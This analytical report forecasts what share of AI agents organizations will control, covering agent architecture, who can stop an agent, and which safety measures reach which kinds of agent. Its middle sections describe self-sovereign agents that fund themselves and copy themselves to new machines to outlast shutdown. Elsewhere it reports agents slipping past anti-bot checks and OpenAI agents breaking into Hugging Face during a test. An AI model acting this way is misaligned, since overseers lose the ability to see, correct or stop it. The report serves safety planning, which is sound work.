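# Forecasting the split between organization-controlled and independent AI agents

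## What an AI agent is and who runs one

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop so that it can carry out many steps toward a goal. Companies run agents that answer customers and write software, individuals run them on their own computers, and a few agents keep working with little or no human direction. This report forecasts what share of agents organizations will control a few years from now.

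An organization-controlled agent is one that an organization has approved, can monitor and can stop. Independent agents are outside any organization's control, whether a private person runs them or nobody does any longer. The split matters for planning safety measures because nearly every measure relies on someone to carry it out. For example, a law that makes employers log what their agents do doesn't cover an agent that a private person runs on a home laptop. If organizations control 95% of agents, rules for organizations would address most of the problem, unless the other 5% do much of the harm. If the share is closer to half, those rules alone leave a large gap, and planners must look for other parties who can still see or stop an agent, such as the company that trained the model or the bank that moves the money.

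### The parts of an agent

Suppose a man buys a kettle online and it leaks. He types one line telling the agent on his computer to get him a refund.

The model is the part that produces text. It continues a given text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, based on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer set by training. On its own, it can do little about the kettle because it can't access the man's mailbox. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, calls such models "stateless" because they keep nothing from one call to the next.

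A second program, which engineers call the scaffold or harness, turns the model into an agent by running it repeatedly. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the procedure as a short algorithm. The program waits for an event, in this case the man's line of text. It collects the earlier conversation and any relevant notes, adds a description of the agent's role and tools, and passes everything to the model. If the model's output is a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. It repeats this until it meets a stopping condition or reaches a maximum number of rounds. In the man's case, the first round might produce a request to search his mailbox for the order. The program would add the confirmation email to the text, and the second round might produce a request to open the shop's returns page. After a few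 more rounds, the agent would have submitted the form and sent the man a message to tell him.

The model can act on the mailbox only by writing requests to the scaffold. Depending on how the man set it up, the scaffold carries out each request, blocks it, or waits for his permission. Whoever controls the scaffold therefore controls much of what the agent can do.

Plenty of older software fills in forms too, but under the definition that *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) uses, an agent revises its behavior as its observations change, which a fixed script does not do. If the shop has moved its returns page, a script fails, while an agent gets the error message back as more text and may then try the site's search box.

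Tools are any functions the scaffold can run for the model, such as a web search, a browser, or a command line. Accounts affect what the agent can do with those tools. For example, an agent that has someone's card number can make purchases that the same model couldn't make without it.

The model doesn't remember earlier tasks, so an agent needs a separate memory. *Memorix* (2026) describes coding agents in which the scaffold loads certain rule files in full before the loop begins and adds ordinary files to the text only when a tool opens them. Other systems search a store for fragments that resemble the current task. A note that the man prefers refunds to vouchers could stay in such a file for years and would still be there if the model were replaced.

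Finally, an agent usually runs on two machines. The scaffold can run on an old laptop, but the model needs much more powerful hardware, often in a data center that belongs to someone else. People who speak of an agent "on my computer" may well mean only the scaffold.

The survey of self-improving systems formally represents an agent at time *t* as a pair, the weights θ and the scaffold Σ, with behavior that depends on both. The model's name is therefore not enough to identify whose agent it is, because a bank and a teenager can run quite different agents on the same weights.

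### Who stands behind it

Up to four parties can be involved in running an agent. The model developer trains the model. A hosting company, or host, runs the model on its own machines and sells access to it. The developer often does this itself. The operator is the person or organization that starts the agent and gives it instructions, accounts and money. The user is whoever makes the requests. The same person can be both operator and user.

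The shop may well use another agent to handle his refund request. Suppose it built one with Breeze, a product of the business-software company HubSpot. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented Breeze among 30 prominent agent products. The shop's staff fill in templates and write no code. Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models and selects the model automatically. The staff decide which tools the agent may use and whether a person must approve its actions. Approval is required by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for example when a complaint is added to the database, can run without it.

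Staufer and colleagues say the platform and the business jointly produce the outcome, and that neither can fully control or see what the other contributes. For example, HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the shop cannot inspect the model. The researchers also found no documented way to stop a running agent in Breeze or in three of the other products. The shop could presumably still revoke the agent's access to its order records, so it makes sense to count this agent as organization-controlled, though "can stop" may have to include cruder methods than a stop button.

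Jozefiak (2026), a hobbyist, describes in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* an agent of his own that "works while I sleep". No employer or IT department oversees the agent, and he chooses its tasks and tools. But it still depends on a company, because it runs on models from the AI company Anthropic, with one large model directing several smaller ones. Other hobbyists install ready-made programs such as OpenClaw.

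| | The shop's customer-service agent | A hobbyist's agent at home |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | OpenAI holds them | The developer holds them, or the hobbyist has a downloaded copy |
| Machine running the model | Servers that OpenAI owns or rents | A developer's or host's servers, or the home computer |
| Scaffold | HubSpot runs it | The hobbyist runs it |
| Instructions and permissions | The shop's staff set them | The hobbyist sets them |
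| Accounts and money | The shop's order records and refunds | The hobbyist's mailbox and bank card |
| User | The shop's customers | The hobbyist |
| Who can cut it off | The shop, HubSpot or OpenAI | The hobbyist, and also the developer or host if the model is rented |

### Renting a model and running a copy

Much in the right-hand column depends on whether the hobbyist rents the model or has a copy of it. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, gives the usual definitions. Anyone may download and run the trained weights of an open-weight model. Claude and GPT, by contrast, are available only through an API, which lets other programs send text to the company's servers and get the model's output back. For the control of agents, what matters is whether the weights can be downloaded, not whether the model is open source, which would also require the training data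 and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe required under the standard definition of open source.

With a rented model, every round of the agent's loop goes through the developer's service, so the developer can keep a record, refuse a request or close the account. These records are also the main source of knowledge about agents. In early 2026, Anthropic used millions of interactions that had passed through its own systems to study how much autonomy people give their agents. Nobody can run the same study on agents in private homes, because once a hobbyist has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't see the agent's work or cut off its access to the model.

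In a common arrangement between these two, the operator uses an open-weight model that runs on someone else's machines, which the phrase "open-weight agent" tends to hide. In *The Unbearable Cheapness of Open Weight Models*, O'Claire (2026) describes setting up an agent called Hermes for web research and choosing DeepSeek V4, an open-weight model, because it was cheap. He was comparing prices per token, which are what hosts charge to run a model on their machines. These hosts are large businesses. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. A host can also see the traffic, unless it commits to not keeping it. But no single host controls access to the model, because an operator it turns away can use the same model through another host.

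A hobbyist who doesn't want to depend on any company can run an open-weight model, and the best of these are close behind the best rented ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a common index and found that on December 3, 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, had reached the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was at 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. But these models are very large. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which even at half a byte each fill about 550 gigabytes, more than almost any home computer can hold in memory. Mozilla's September figures are a better guide to what a private person can run. The best model that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the top of Mozilla's index, while the best that fits on one server scored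 ten points below.

Cost, however, gives hobbyists a reason to leave the big developers, because an agent that runs all night uses a lot of tokens. Claude Fable 5.2, the top-scoring public model in Raschka's comparison, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. In June, O'Claire saw DeepSeek's model at 9 cents where Anthropic's cost $5, though DeepSeek has since at least doubled its output prices. At these prices, hobbyists seem more likely to move to cheaper hosts than to home computers, at least for demanding work.

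### What agents can do in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run by itself, and agents typically finish several times faster than people. An agent built on GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with tasks that take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated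 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, and the update finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

AI agents do less well at work that needs judgment. METR also had models design new evaluations for its researchers to score, and Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of them useful. But METR now rates the newest models' attempts as borderline, an improvement on those of a year ago, which fell clearly short.

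Reports from inside companies show the same unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI published measurements of how well agents did its own researchers' work. According to the main results, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help and failed 75% of the complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs trained models.

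Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that the benchmarks mislead. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the horizons forecasters infer from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in-house. Part of the gap arises, as METR itself explains, because its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while office work depends on earlier conversations and shared background knowledge. Two tests of Claude Fable 5.2 show how much a verdict depends on the standard. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried it and five other models on actual tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee.

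For a safety planner, the strengths in this profile matter more than the average. An agent that makes a poor colleague can still be very good at tasks with checkable results, such as breaking into a computer, and METR's own suite includes cybersecurity tasks. This skill also spreads beyond the companies that rent out models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best downloadable model on Epoch's index of cyber ability matched the score closed models had reached about half a year earlier.

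Operators are also leaving agents alone for longer. In Anthropic's study, the longest stretches that its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concludes that existing models could already work with more autonomy than people give them. According to The Decoder's account of the study, new users let the agent act without any approvals in about a fifth of sessions, and people give it more freedom as they gain experience. If that is right, the amount of unsupervised work agents do would keep growing for a while even if no developer released another model.

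## What makes an agent independent, and how to count a share

Long stretches of unsupervised work are a poor sign of independence. A bank's agent may work all night without asking for approval, and the bank can still shut it down in the morning. Four questions are more useful: who is responsible for the agent, who supervises it, who pays for it and who can stop it. For the refund agent in the kettle case, the shop is an answer to all four, although HubSpot and OpenAI could also stop the agent. Other agents have different people in these roles, or nobody.

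### Four questions about control

When an agent does damage, whoever answers for it bears the consequences, since the software can't. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that legal systems put liability on developers, deployers or operators. It gives the example of a federal judge in Florida who in 2025 refused to dismiss a product liability suit against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide.

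In the purely theoretical *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) distinguishes an agent's principal from its owner. The principal is the person or organization the agent acts for. The owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down. A customer can be the principal of an agent that a vendor owns. Ferreira holds the principal accountable while the agent has authority to act for them, and the owner accountable when nobody has given the agent such authority.

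*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) sets a demanding standard for supervision, under which people must be able to watch an agent in real time and override it where necessary. Many products fall short of this even inside companies. Of the 30 that Staufer and colleagues examined, 12 offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a rate limit. For many business products, the public documents don't show whether a customer can follow individual runs. Sorting agents therefore requires a weaker standard: somebody knows that the agent is running, can find out what it has done, and checks often enough to notice trouble, though how often is enough remains a matter of judgment.

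An agent also needs tokens and usually a server, and someone has to pay for them. The payer can end most agents by cancelling the card, without understanding anything about them. The payer may not be the person who supervises the agent. For example, an employee may charge a private agent to the department's account, or a parent may pay for a teenager's agent.

Stopping is the hardest of the four to assess, because several parties can usually stop part of an agent. Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that the developer, the business that deploys the agent and the company that runs the infrastructure can each stop part of it, but none can stop all of it. A stop at one point can also affect far more agents than anyone intended. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality,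 so it withdrew the models from everyone. Any agent that ran on them, whether a company's or a hobbyist's, lost access until it returned in stages, ending on July 1.

Perez also had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 incidents of harm from a public database. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents analyzed, nobody stopped the system. In cases where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly the technical means for agentic systems, and mostly a clear legal authority for harms such as fraud and deepfakes. The database includes only incidents that became public, so the 80% may not apply to agents in general. But it suggests that formal power to stop an agent is weak evidence that someone will use it. The useful test for classifying an agent is whether a party can end its work permanently, rather than only make it slower or more expensive.

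### Five classes of agent

Together, the answers yield five classes.

| Class | Who answers for it | Who supervises it | Who pays for it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization-controlled agent | The organization | Its staff | The organization | The organization |
| Unsanctioned workplace agent | The employee, and perhaps the employer | The employee | Either of them | The employee, and the employer once it finds out |
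| Personal agent | A private person | The same person | The same person | The same person |
| Unattended agent | Its last operator, in principle | Nobody | Whoever still has an open account | The account holder or the host, if they notice |
| Self-funding agent | Whoever launched it, in principle | Sometimes its owner, sometimes nobody | The agent, from its earnings | The host, and anyone who holds its keys |

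Some agents fit more than one row. A trading firm's agent may well earn more than it costs, and an agent that covers its own costs can keep running after its owner loses interest. Asking the questions in a fixed order avoids counting such agents twice. If an organization has approved the agent and can monitor and stop it, the agent is organization-controlled, whatever it earns. If not, and an employee is running it for work, it is an unsanctioned workplace agent. Any other agent whose earnings cover its costs is self-funding. The rest are personal if somebody supervises them and unattended if nobody does.

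Unsanctioned workplace agents are neither organization-controlled nor independent. The employer hasn't approved them and doesn't know what they do, but it usually owns the laptop, the network and the data, so it could stop them as soon as it found them. "Independent" therefore covers only personal, unattended and self-funding agents. If a study found that organizations control 90% of agents, the other 10% could not all be assumed independent, because some might be unsanctioned workplace agents.

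### Independent and self-directed

"Autonomous" can mean that no organization controls an agent or that the agent needs no prompting. A self-directed agent chooses its next task without a person's instruction, and it may or may not be independent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, so an agent's level of autonomy does not determine whose agent it is.

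Agent products for companies are often more autonomous than those for consumers. Staufer and colleagues found six business platforms whose agents can start when an email arrives or a database changes and then finish the job without human involvement. The ordinary chat versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, which many individuals use, carry out one set of actions and wait for the next prompt. Even an agent that starts on a trigger is not yet self-directed, because staff decided beforehand what it should do with the email. It would be self-directed if it chose which of the company's problems to work on next. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, treats autonomy as a matter of degree and, citing a 2025 source, describes fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation.

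Hu and Rong (2026) make a similar distinction in *Sovereign Agents*. They call an agent autonomous if it works without continuous human direction, and sovereign to the degree that no single outside party can shut it down. An agent on a company's cloud can be highly autonomous but not sovereign at all. A program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, may follow rigid rules without any discretion, yet even its author may be unable to switch it off.

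### The far end of the scale

Qu and colleagues describe what an agent outside everyone's control would look like. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains and manages the resources it needs to keep running. It makes its own plans and decisions and carries them out through digital interfaces, and no person has to stay involved. It has four properties:

- Operational independence: it performs its tasks without real-time human oversight.
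- Resource autonomy: it can obtain, manage and spend enough money or computing to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on other machines, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behavior, strategies or tools when its surroundings change.

They describe four levels leading to such an agent, with less human control at each level. Level 1 covers ordinary agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks. A human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment, and can end the agent by shutting down the process or revoking its credentials. The bank's agent and the hobbyist's are both at Level 1.

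The self-funding class begins at Level 2. A Level 2 agent holds its own money, for example in a cryptocurrency wallet, where whoever has the secret key controls the funds. Its expected earnings at least cover its running costs, so its sponsor can no longer shut it down by withdrawing funding. But it still depends on a particular host, which can shut it down however much money it has.

At Level 3, the agent can rent new machines, transfer its keys and memory to them and keep running. A host can then do little to stop it by closing one account, as long as new copies start faster than they can be shut down. At Level 4, the agent can also revise its strategies and code when a platform changes its rules or a source of income ends, and it no longer needs its developer for maintenance.

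In terms of the four questions, an agent that moves up the levels first has nobody paying for it, then nobody who can stop it, and finally no need for anyone's supervision. Somebody is still legally responsible for it, but a court may struggle to trace harm back to that person once the agent has copied and changed itself many times. Qu and colleagues suggest attaching legal obligations to the agent's funds, which a court could freeze or seize, and keeping some liability for people who enable or profit from the launch.

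Nobody is known to have built a fully self-sovereign agent. Qu and colleagues acknowledged in April 2026 that none existed, and pointed only to partial cases such as Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a cryptocurrency wallet. They also assume that the developer sets the agent's overall goal, such as earning a steady income, and that the agent never rewrites it. So even a Level 4 agent could have nobody in charge and still be pursuing a goal that a person gave it.

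Real systems probably don't fit the ladder neatly. Hu and Rong look separately at each layer of technology under an agent and find that human control can disappear at one layer and survive at another. Humans can also lose control of just one decision. Freysa, an experimental agent, had the final say over a prize fund, and people could change its decision only by persuading it, but it had no comparable power over anything else.

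### Hard cases

An agent that an employee secretly runs for work on a company laptop is an unsanctioned workplace agent. If the IT department finds it, checks it and decides to keep it under supervision, it becomes organization-controlled, even though the software hasn't changed. An agent that books the employee's family holiday on the same laptop is personal because it does no work for the firm.

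Agents that organizations don't know about appear to be common. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports a survey in which 82% of organizations had, within the past year, discovered at least one agent or automated workflow that their security or IT staff had not known about. According to The Paypers, Token Security, a security company, commissioned the survey, which covered 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. The figure is a share of organizations, not of agents, so a firm with one unknown agent and 5,000 known ones counts the same as a firm that knows of none of its agents.

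A home agent that runs on a company's model is personal, although the company can disrupt it. In April 2026 Anthropic blocked customers from using their Claude subscriptions to power outside agent programs such as OpenClaw, though owners could still connect these programs to Claude by paying separately, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). The following month Anthropic restored support on paid plans, with a separate monthly credit for such use, while OpenAI courted Anthropic's heavy users, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Anthropic could change what these agents cost over a weekend, but it did not set their tasks, and an owner who disliked the new terms could switch to another developer's model.

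Forgotten agents are harder to classify. Obsidian Security, a vendor, describes a scenario in which an employee builds an agent for a good reason and later leaves the company. The company closes the employee's account but overlooks the agent's own credentials, so the agent keeps using company systems while nobody receives its alerts. In the sorting order above, this agent is unattended and therefore independent, because a company can't monitor or stop an agent that nobody there remembers.

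An agent that the company has lost track of counts as independent, because owning the credentials doesn't help the company stop the agent until somebody discovers it. Once somebody does and takes charge of it, the agent is organization-controlled again. One could reasonably count it as the company's throughout, since the company still owns the credentials. The choice could noticeably change the organizational share, because the Cloud Security Alliance also found that organizations are weak at retiring their agents.

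An agent may earn enough to pay its own costs while its developer keeps a key to its wallet. In the version that Qu and colleagues call a shared wallet, the agent and all its copies draw on one pool of money, and the developer can hinder them by withdrawing it. Such an agent is self-funding but far from self-sovereign if the developer is a private person, and organization-controlled if the developer is a company that approved the agent and can monitor and stop it.

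Qu and colleagues also describe a version with two wallets. The agent pays its running costs from one and moves part of any surplus into the other, which it shares with the developer. The developer profits but can't cut off the money the agent needs to run. Qu and colleagues expect both versions to appear earlier than fully separate wallets because developers make money from them. If so, a person will have a financial interest in what many of the first self-funding agents do.

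A company's agent that does things the company never permitted is still organization-controlled as long as the company can find it and stop it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 were organization-controlled throughout, even though OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to them. If we counted agents as independent whenever they misbehaved, organizations' agents would be well-behaved by definition, and we could learn nothing from the split about how well organizations control them. An agent that keeps running on machines beyond the company's reach counts as independent from then on.

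### What a share can be a share of

Even if researchers could sort every agent correctly, the split would depend on what they counted. They could count registered agents, active agents, actions taken, computation used, money moved or access held. Tokens are a convenient measure of computation. Access concerns what an agent could do if something went wrong, such as make payments without a person's approval.

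Counting agents also requires deciding what counts as one agent. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), which models how populations of agents might grow, counts active AI systems rather than machines, processes or API calls. Restarting a system or copying its weights adds to the count only if it results in another active system. Similarly, it seems best to count the shop's refund agent once, even if it starts afresh for each of 500 complaints a day. A hobbyist's agent in which one large model directs several smaller ones also counts as one agent, because one person starts and stops the models together.

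An invented example shows how much the unit matters. A town has 1,000 active agents. Organizations control 900, and the other 100 are independent. The organizations' agents mostly wait for customers. Each day, each one takes 20 actions, uses 2,000 tokens per action and handles $400 in orders and refunds. The independent agents run continuously. Each day, each one takes 300 actions, uses 5,000 tokens per action and spends $10. On the town's register, organizations have listed 1,500 agents, 600 of which no longer run, and private owners have listed 20.

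| Unit | Organization-controlled | Independent | Organizations' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 1,500 | 20 | 99% |
| Active agents | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Actions per day | 18,000 | 30,000 | 38% |
| Tokens per day | 36 million | 150 million | 19% |
| Money moved per day | $360,000 | $1,000 | 99.7% |
| Agents that can pay without approval | 90 | 60 | 60% |

A newspaper could truthfully report either that organizations control 90% of the town's agents or that independent agents take most of the actions there. If organizations control a share *p* of agents, and the average independent agent does *r* times as much of something as the average organizational one, the organizations' share of that activity is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*). This falls below half when *r* exceeds *p* / (1 − *p*). When organizations control 90% of agents, *r* has to be above 9, and in the example it is 15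 for actions. At 99%, independent agents would have to be more than 99 times as active, so a very large majority is hard to outweigh through higher activity.

Real counts diverge just as widely. ERC-8004 is a standard for listing AI agents on blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) gives 173,473 registrations on three blockchains in May 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid file and a declared service. That leaves roughly 12,000 agents, and a declared service doesn't prove that anything is running. On Ethereum, 1% of the wallets held 58.5% of the registered agents, so a few owners can shift the whole count. Some of these owners are platforms that register agents for others, so the registered owner may not be the operator.

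Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, measured the same registry in August and counted 386,665 registered identities on 26 blockchains. Their totals for Base and Ethereum are lower than those from May, which suggests that the two teams counted differently. Of 605 wallets sampled from agents offering tools, 445 had sent at least one transaction since January. They also found 11.64 million payments on one blockchain in 30 days through a payment system meant for agents. These payments totaled $639,049, an average of about five cents, which is little money compared with the number of registered identities.

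Another approach is to look at the tools agents use. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools that developers had published between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Stein used a language model to sort the tools by whether they read data, analyze it or change something, and human experts agreed with it in 81% of the cases they checked. Tools that change something, such as those that edit files or send emails, made up 36% of all tools but 65% of downloads.

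Companies' share depends even more on the unit counted. Registered companies such as PayPal, Stripe and Google published 8,469 of the tools, less than 5%. But their servers accounted for 45 million of the 78 million downloads, or 58%.

Neither number measures the organizations' share of agents, because the publisher of a tool is usually not the operator of the agent that uses it. A hobbyist's agent may browse the web with Microsoft's tool, and a bank's agent may depend on a tool that a volunteer wrote. Downloads also record only installations, and Stein could not observe whether an agent ever called the tool. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures. The data exclude tools that companies build for internal use and so probably understate what organizations' agents do.

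The study is better evidence about agents' access to tools. For example, the number of public servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, which shows how quickly agents of every class are gaining the means to move money.

### Why there is no census

Nobody has counted the world's active agents, and no existing source could supply the number. A private person can start an agent without telling anyone. A model developer can count only the accounts and tokens on its own service. Websites can't reliably count the agents that visit them. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of 30 products publish stable identifiers that websites could use to recognize them, and that six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

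Collections of incidents don't supply the missing data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) samples public disclosures, so its counts depend on who publishes. It records each event once, however many victims it had. It doesn't include how many agents were running, so it can't be used to calculate how often agents fail or whether independent ones fail more often.

Any estimate of the split must therefore combine partial counts in different units. Below, a share means a share of active agents unless another unit is named, and an agent is active if it has done any work in the past 30 days. The second unit is tokens, because hosts and developers meter them and they roughly indicate how much agents do. For estimating how much harm agents could cause, the relevant unit is the access they hold, which has the least data.

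## Which safety measures depend on who controls the agent

Suppose an agent begins filing false refund claims with hundreds of shops. If a company runs it, a manager can find the claims in its log and revoke its access. If a private person runs it, there is no manager, but the model's developer may notice the pattern and close the account. If the owner has forgotten the agent and it uses a downloaded model, the shops and the payment services have to stop the claims themselves.

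The argument that the mix of agents matters for safety has three steps:

1. Every safety measure acts through a control point, a place where some party can see, limit or stop an agent.
2. Different classes of agent have different control points.
3. The mix of classes therefore limits a measure's coverage, which is the share of agents, or of the expected harm from agents, that the measure reaches.

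The second step is the most doubtful because it is only partly true. A model's training affects every agent that runs on the model, whether a company or an individual operates it. The mix of organization-controlled and independent agents therefore matters only to the extent that safety relies on measures that only some parties can carry out, such as an employer's approval rules. The share of agents a measure reaches also sets only an upper limit on its benefit. For example, an employer can log every action its agents take, but this prevents no harm if nobody reads the logs.

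| Measure | Organization-controlled | Unsanctioned workplace | Personal | Unattended | Self-funding | What decides its reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training of the model | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Whether anyone has retrained a downloaded model |
| Developer's monitoring and account bans | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Whether the model runs on the developer's service |
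| Employer's permissions, logs and approvals | Yes | After discovery | No | After discovery, if the agent is the employer's own | No | Whether the employer knows about the agent |
| Hosts | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Whether the agent needs rented machines |
| Payment services and websites | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Whether the agent uses them and they can recognize it |
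| Agent identifiers | Likely | Unlikely | If services demand them | Possibly out of date | If services demand them | Whether others refuse agents without one |
| Liability and regulation | Yes | Partly | Little | Little | Little | Whether a court or regulator can find someone to hold responsible |

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments instead of agents and reach a similar conclusion in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. In the simplest case, one organization governs every agent in the system. In the next, several organizations agree on common rules. In the last, agents meet on the open internet, where nobody has authority over all of them. At each step, more of the useful controls are outside the deploying organization's reach. These tiers don't match the classes above, since a bank's well-run agent enters an open environment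 as soon as it deals with a stranger's agent. The bank can then be harmed by other parties' agents even if it controls its own perfectly.

### Training and the developer's service

Training covers the most agents because its effects remain in a model's weights, whoever runs it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare training to teaching people to drive. Traffic lights and speed cameras also make roads safer, but they are external to the driver. The equivalent for agents is what the paper calls agent infrastructure, meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it interacts with the world.

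A model that has learned to refuse fraud will usually refuse it whether an individual or a bank runs the model. But someone who has downloaded the model can train it further and undo the refusals, which is one reason some developers remove hazardous material from the training data before they release weights. Training also can't supply facts that the model has no access to. For example, the model may be unable to tell a true refund claim from a false one, because the two can be worded identically.

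For now, a few companies' training decisions affect most of the prominent products. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in their index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, with agents from Chinese developers the main exceptions. This makes evaluation easier, because testers can concentrate on a handful of models. But if a new version of one model is less safe, many products become less safe at once. The index covers conditions at the end of 2025 and includes only well-known products that need little setup, so it is weak evidence about the models behind agents that people assemble themselves.

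Outsiders often can't check how safe these products are. The index has eight safety fields for each product, 240 in all, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them. Business platforms, where organizational control should be strongest, had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety fields empty, against 44% for chat products. Only four products had a system card (a developer's safety report) that covered the agent and not just the model. Testing the model alone isn't enough, because dangerous behavior can also come from an agent's tools, memory and planning. The researchers relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, so some companies may have tested their agents thoroughly without publishing the results, and customers can't tell which ones did.

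The developer's second control point is its own service, where it can look for signs of misuse and close accounts. This is one of the few measures that work on an unattended agent, because the developer doesn't need the operator's cooperation or the scaffold's location. It works only as long as the agent gets its model through that service.

Even on its own service, a developer receives the text of each call but may not know who the operator's customers are or what the agent does with its tools. A business that files refund claims for its customers might produce much the same traffic as the fraudulent agent. The developer would then have to choose between strict filters that cut off the honest business and loose ones that miss the fraud.

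### The employer's controls

An employer can do more than anyone else on the list. It can decide in advance what an agent may access, monitor what the agent does, require approval for risky steps and revoke that access. Chan and colleagues call the technical form of this an oversight layer. It combines a monitoring system that detects when an agent's work needs attention with an interface that lets somebody step in, for example to reject an action or give the agent missing information. The layer can also record who approved what, so the company can later establish who was responsible.

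Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found two common ways of using agents in mid-2026. Some firms let agents work fairly freely on internal tasks where a person or a program can check the result, such as writing code. Others use agents to serve customers but limit them to narrow jobs, such as extracting information from documents or answering questions according to a handbook. Both kinds of firm accept less flexibility or more checking in return for control. The owner of a personal agent such as OpenClaw doesn't have to make this trade. Reid and colleagues note that consumers can "self-approve" their agents, whereas an employee's plan needs approval from a risk or compliance department.

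The employer's controls also work without anyone else's cooperation. Chan and colleagues observe that oversight layers and tools for undoing an agent's actions are useful even if few organizations adopt them, but agent identifiers are useful only if other parties recognize them. The measures a single company can adopt on its own therefore mostly cover agents it already controls, while many of those that would cover other people's agents need wide agreement first.

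The speed of human review is the main limit on a company's oversight of its own agents. An error can spread through a group of agents before a person has read the first alert, and copies made from one specification all share its flaws. Reid and colleagues therefore expect oversight to move from case-by-case review toward automatic limits. The company's controls apply to an unsanctioned workplace agent only after the employer finds it, and they don't apply to personal agents.

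### Hosts, payment services and websites

An agent usually has to use a system that someone else owns to do much damage. It may rent a server, send money or log in to a website, and the company that runs each service can refuse it. If an agent funds itself and has no owner in charge, these companies may be the only ones who can intervene.

A hosting company can switch off the machine an agent runs on, whatever the agent's class, but it can't switch off a home computer. Chan and colleagues consider having auditors check that cloud companies run only agents certified to meet certain safety standards, but warn that this could achieve little if many users modify agents and deploy them on their own. Payment services have a simpler task because they can freeze a suspicious transfer without knowing whether a person or an agent ordered it, though they can detect only harm that involves money.

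Websites first have to recognize the agent. The puzzles they use to tell people from programs have become unreliable, and some developers help their agents avoid detection. According to Staufer and colleagues, Browser Use advertises that its agent can get past anti-bot systems, and Amazon threatened legal action against the search company Perplexity because its Comet browser agent did not identify itself.

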